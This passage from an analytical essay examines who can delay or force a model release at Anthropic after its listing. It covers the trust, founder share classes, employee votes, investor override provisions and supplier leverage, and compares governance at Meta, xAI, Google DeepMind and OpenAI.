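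The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it looks, because one of its four seats has an extra approval requirement. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's decision when it fills this "designated" seat or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, employees vote on the decision.

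This is the best available account of what the Class E shares are for. It fits the prospectus, which gives employees votes on "certain limited matters", and an earlier report that they would break ties on some issues (Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026)). Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board.

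The trust can therefore fill three seats freely and the founders can fill three. The remaining director must be someone the trust wants and either the committee or the staff will accept. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 and won their dispute with the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote in a similar dispute, but only over one seat.

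*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned that employees who own shares may side with investors. But employees would be voting on a person, perhaps long before anyone knew which model that person would have to judge, so a particular launch's effect on their wealth might not sway their votes much.

In October the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on an AI safety forum. The trust had not yet filled its fourth seat. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. If the new charter keeps that rule, he will decide any three-to-three vote until the trust fills the seat.

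### Can investors still override the trust?

Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* discusses these "failsafe" provisions, which Fried and Reiter called a kill switch. A version of them remains in which, according to 凤凰网, the holders of 85 percent of the ordinary stock can vote to end the trust. The trust can also dissolve itself if the board approves.

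However, investors would gain little by using this power while the founders' Class F share exists. Ordinary shareholders take control only when both the trust and that share are gone. If investors ended the trust first, the founders would have a majority of the votes for every board seat.

The founders may also be able to block such a vote. Amazon has 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock, Google has 13.4 percent, and a charitable fund that Anthropic created has about 5 percent, all of it non-voting, so at most about two-thirds of the stock is Class A. The founders' ordinary shares make up roughly 14 or 15 percent of the Class A stock, and any group with more than 15 percent can prevent an 85 percent majority. If their ordinary shares count toward the total, the founders would need only a few more votes from employees or friendly investors to block it. Their blocking power would shrink as they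 gave shares away, unless they kept the votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei already votes the shares of two charities.

The kill switch therefore threatens the trust mainly when founders and investors agree. Fried and Reiter expected it to make guardians more likely to give in to investors. The listing seems to have changed the trustees' main worry from investors alone to investors and founders together.

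| Party | Whom it can replace | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Four directors, one of them subject to extra approval | The other trustees, or 85 percent of ordinary stock by ending the trust |
| Founders, jointly | Three directors | Nobody, while at least three remain in their company |
| Board | The chief executive | The trust and the founders, each for its own seats |
| Public shareholders | Nobody, unless the founders are deadlocked | Not applicable, but they can sell |
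| Employees | Nobody directly, but they can settle a dispute over one director | Management can dismiss individual employees |

### If the trust's directors want a delay

Imagine Anthropic has a profitable new model ready to launch. The trust's four directors want three more months of testing, but the founders and most public shareholders want to launch now.

Anthropic's management starts with an advantage over the directors. The company's safety rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, leave the final judgment on risk assessments and release plans to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, as Sharma explains. Directors who disagreed would have to overturn a decision that management is entitled to make.

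Management may argue that releasing the model adds little risk because other companies' models already pose the same danger. If the case for release relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report first. Either could then block the release by refusing, and the directors would not have to overturn a decision. But management would have a reason to base its case on something else, such as the strength of its safeguards.

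Otherwise the directors need a majority on the board. Two of the trust's directors, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they would probably hear about the problem early. But the committee only helps oversee safety, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release.

The founders' three directors would presumably vote against a delay, so all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for it. Suppose each of the three whom the trust chose freely is 90 percent likely to do so, and the fourth, who also had to satisfy the nominating committee or the staff, is 50 percent likely. The delay would then pass 36 percent of the time. If the trust had chosen all four freely, and each was 90 percent likely to vote for the delay, it would pass 66 percent of the time. One compromise seat could therefore nearly halve the trust's chance of winning the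 vote.

If the delay passed, the founders could not dismiss the directors who voted for it. A shareholder who sued would probably lose, because a public benefit corporation's directors are allowed to put safety ahead of profit. The founders and investors could try to reach the 85 percent needed to end the trust, but shareholders who didn't vote might count against them.

Informal pressure would probably be more effective. The board could dismiss a chief executive who refused to carry out the delay, but the founders could use their votes to keep him on the board. The other founders and much of the staff might also threaten to leave with him, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

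### If the founders want a delay

The founders might instead want three more months of testing while the trust's four directors want to launch. This could happen if the directors thought a less careful rival would otherwise win the market, or that the model's medical benefits were too large to postpone.

The founders would not need to win a vote, because the chief executive could decline to release the model. The trust's four directors could overrule him only if all of them agreed to order a launch or replace him. With the same chances of holding firm as before, they would succeed 36 percent of the time, so the founders' delay would survive 64 percent of the time. Under the same board, a delay is therefore much more likely if management wants it than if management opposes it.

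Public shareholders could not outvote the founders unless the founders disagreed. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a board candidate, three oppose the candidate and one abstains. If 70 percent of Class A votes favor the candidate, so will 70 percent of Class F votes, and the candidate will win. A split among the founders would therefore give public shareholders control of three seats, though not a majority of the board.

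The trustees might also disagree with their own directors. They could replace three of the four without anyone's approval, which would end the attempt to force a launch. In the first scenario, however, if the designated director opposed the delay, the trustees might be unable to remove that person without winning a staff vote.

The two scenarios favor safety only if the founders are cautious. If the founders became reckless, the arrangement would make it hard for anyone else to slow them down.

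### Gaps in the documents

It is still unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Sharma asks how Anthropic would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the trust, and who makes sure that management gets the required approvals before a launch. A board can usually overrule its chief executive, but it may learn of a decision to release a model too late to do so.

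Very few outsiders could enforce the trust agreement. To do so, a shareholder or group must have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep them until any lawsuit ends. At November's share price, that stake would be worth roughly $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties most likely to have broken it. Members of the public cannot enforce it, although the trust exists for their benefit.

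### Suppliers without votes

Amazon and Google cannot vote on Anthropic's directors, but they sell it computing power and have contracts that affect its funding. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A delayed launch could make Anthropic miss a target and lose that funding while it was also short of revenue. Broadcom supplies equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, which could reach $42 billion at 9 percent interest. It also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, it would owe about $3.8 billion in interest for the first year, whether or not it had a new model to sell.

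Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The listing has also made it easier for Anthropic to resist such pressure. Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale, compared with $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from September 2026.

Sharma recommends that companies test whether they could afford a 90-day delay. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If postponing one model cost it a quarter of that, it would lose $4.2 billion, less than 4 percent of the money it had just raised. The trust's directors could therefore insist on a delay without bankrupting the company, which the stewards in Weiss's example could not do. This protection may not last, because Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over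 a longer period.

### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic's best-known real delay resembles the second scenario, except that nobody is known to have opposed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced the training delay and the release pause. The release pause will last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, though smaller-scale research continues.

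None of Anthropic's principals, including the trust and the board, is publicly known to have required or asked for any of this. No American law required it either, since California's SB 53 does not regulate when developers train a model.

Investors had little reason to expect them. In a reading of the prospectus published a month earlier, Mowshowitz took it to say that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He also took it to say that Anthropic's business depended on using AI to improve AI, and would fall behind its rivals' if this failed. The founders could change course without consulting the new shareholders.

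Jacob Coxon's resignation in September may have contributed to the decision, but Amodei's own views are enough to explain it. He had already argued that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers had to slow down because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer.

The pause is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's founders will give up some speed for safety and that its structure lets them, but hardly any evidence that the trust could make them. The same is true of Anthropic's rejection of the Pentagon's terms earlier in the year, which was also management's decision. A dispute in January would be more informative, for instance if Amodei wanted to start training but the trust's directors thought the company's security was still too weak.

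The delay may also have had little effect on the wider danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continued and its rivals did not have to stop. The extra time could still help Anthropic prevent the theft or misuse of its own models, a benefit the estimate does not measure.

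In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the September essay, arguing that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A slower race may suit the leading company, but Anthropic accepted a delay that did not bind its rivals. Amodei seems to agree that voluntary restraint isn't enough. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each company, and would limit how quickly AI could take over improving AI. Such laws would create a principal that could require a pause at every American developer, including those whose founders did not want one.

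### One controller at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI through its owner, SpaceX. Either could order a pause, and nobody inside the company could overrule him. But Zuckerberg could also replace a Meta director who demanded a pause he did not want, and Musk could do the same at SpaceX.

One controller can also abandon a mission easily. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which began as a public benefit corporation, had dropped that status the year before without announcing it. Anthropic's founders would have to deal with a trust that elects most of the board if they tried to do the same.

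Google DeepMind is harder to classify. It belongs to Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have slightly more than half of the votes but do not run the company day to day. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected the more independent legal structure DeepMind's leaders had sought for years. Alphabet's managers can therefore overrule DeepMind's on a release, and Page and Brin can replace the directors who oversee those managers.

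The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, asks independent experts to grade developers. The grades below come from its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*.

| Developer | Who has the most voting power | Who inside the company could impose a delay on management | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders jointly, but a trust elects most directors | The board, if all the trust's directors agree | C+ |
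| OpenAI | A foundation appoints every director | The foundation's safety committee | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Two founders of its parent company | Alphabet's managers or board | C |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody whom he cannot replace | D |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Nobody whom he cannot replace | D |

The two companies with a single controller have the lowest grades in the table, as supporters of divided control would expect. But the grades were a year old by December 2026, and they measure published policies and practices, not how much harm a company's models are likely to do. They also depend partly on governance, so if the experts gave Anthropic credit for having a trust, its higher grade does not show that trusts make companies safer.

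Five companies are also too few to establish a pattern. If control had nothing to do with safety, the two single-controller companies would still take the bottom two places by chance one time in ten. The pattern is less clear across the whole index, where the lowest grade, a D−, went to Alibaba, which no one person controls. But Chinese companies publish less about safety and face different laws, so Alibaba does not disprove the pattern either.

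The founders' own attitudes are an even bigger problem for the comparison. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, set up a company with a public mission, and later gave a trust power over its board. People who do that are probably more careful than average to begin with. They might have run the company just as cautiously if they had kept all the votes, at least until one of them changed their mind or left. Giving Meta a trust might also change little if Zuckerberg chose the first trustees.

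Anthropic is no longer a clear example of either divided control or a single controller. When it received its C+, its founders did not have a guaranteed majority of general votes. They do now, and the trust has a majority of the board seats. If Anthropic's grade rises or falls, supporters of either structure could cite the change as evidence for their view.

Changes within one company would be better evidence than differences between companies, just as changes within each bank were when state and federal examiners took turns inspecting it. Anthropic's charter makes such a change likely eventually. The Class F share disappears if the founders' joint company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, and after ten years the founders can choose to give it up. The trust would then no longer face a founder majority. The board would also switch to three-year terms, with about a third of the seats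 up for election each year, so a hostile investor could not replace all the other directors at once. If Anthropic's managers then began to postpone models for longer, or the board began to overrule them, the effect of the founders' control would be much easier to judge.
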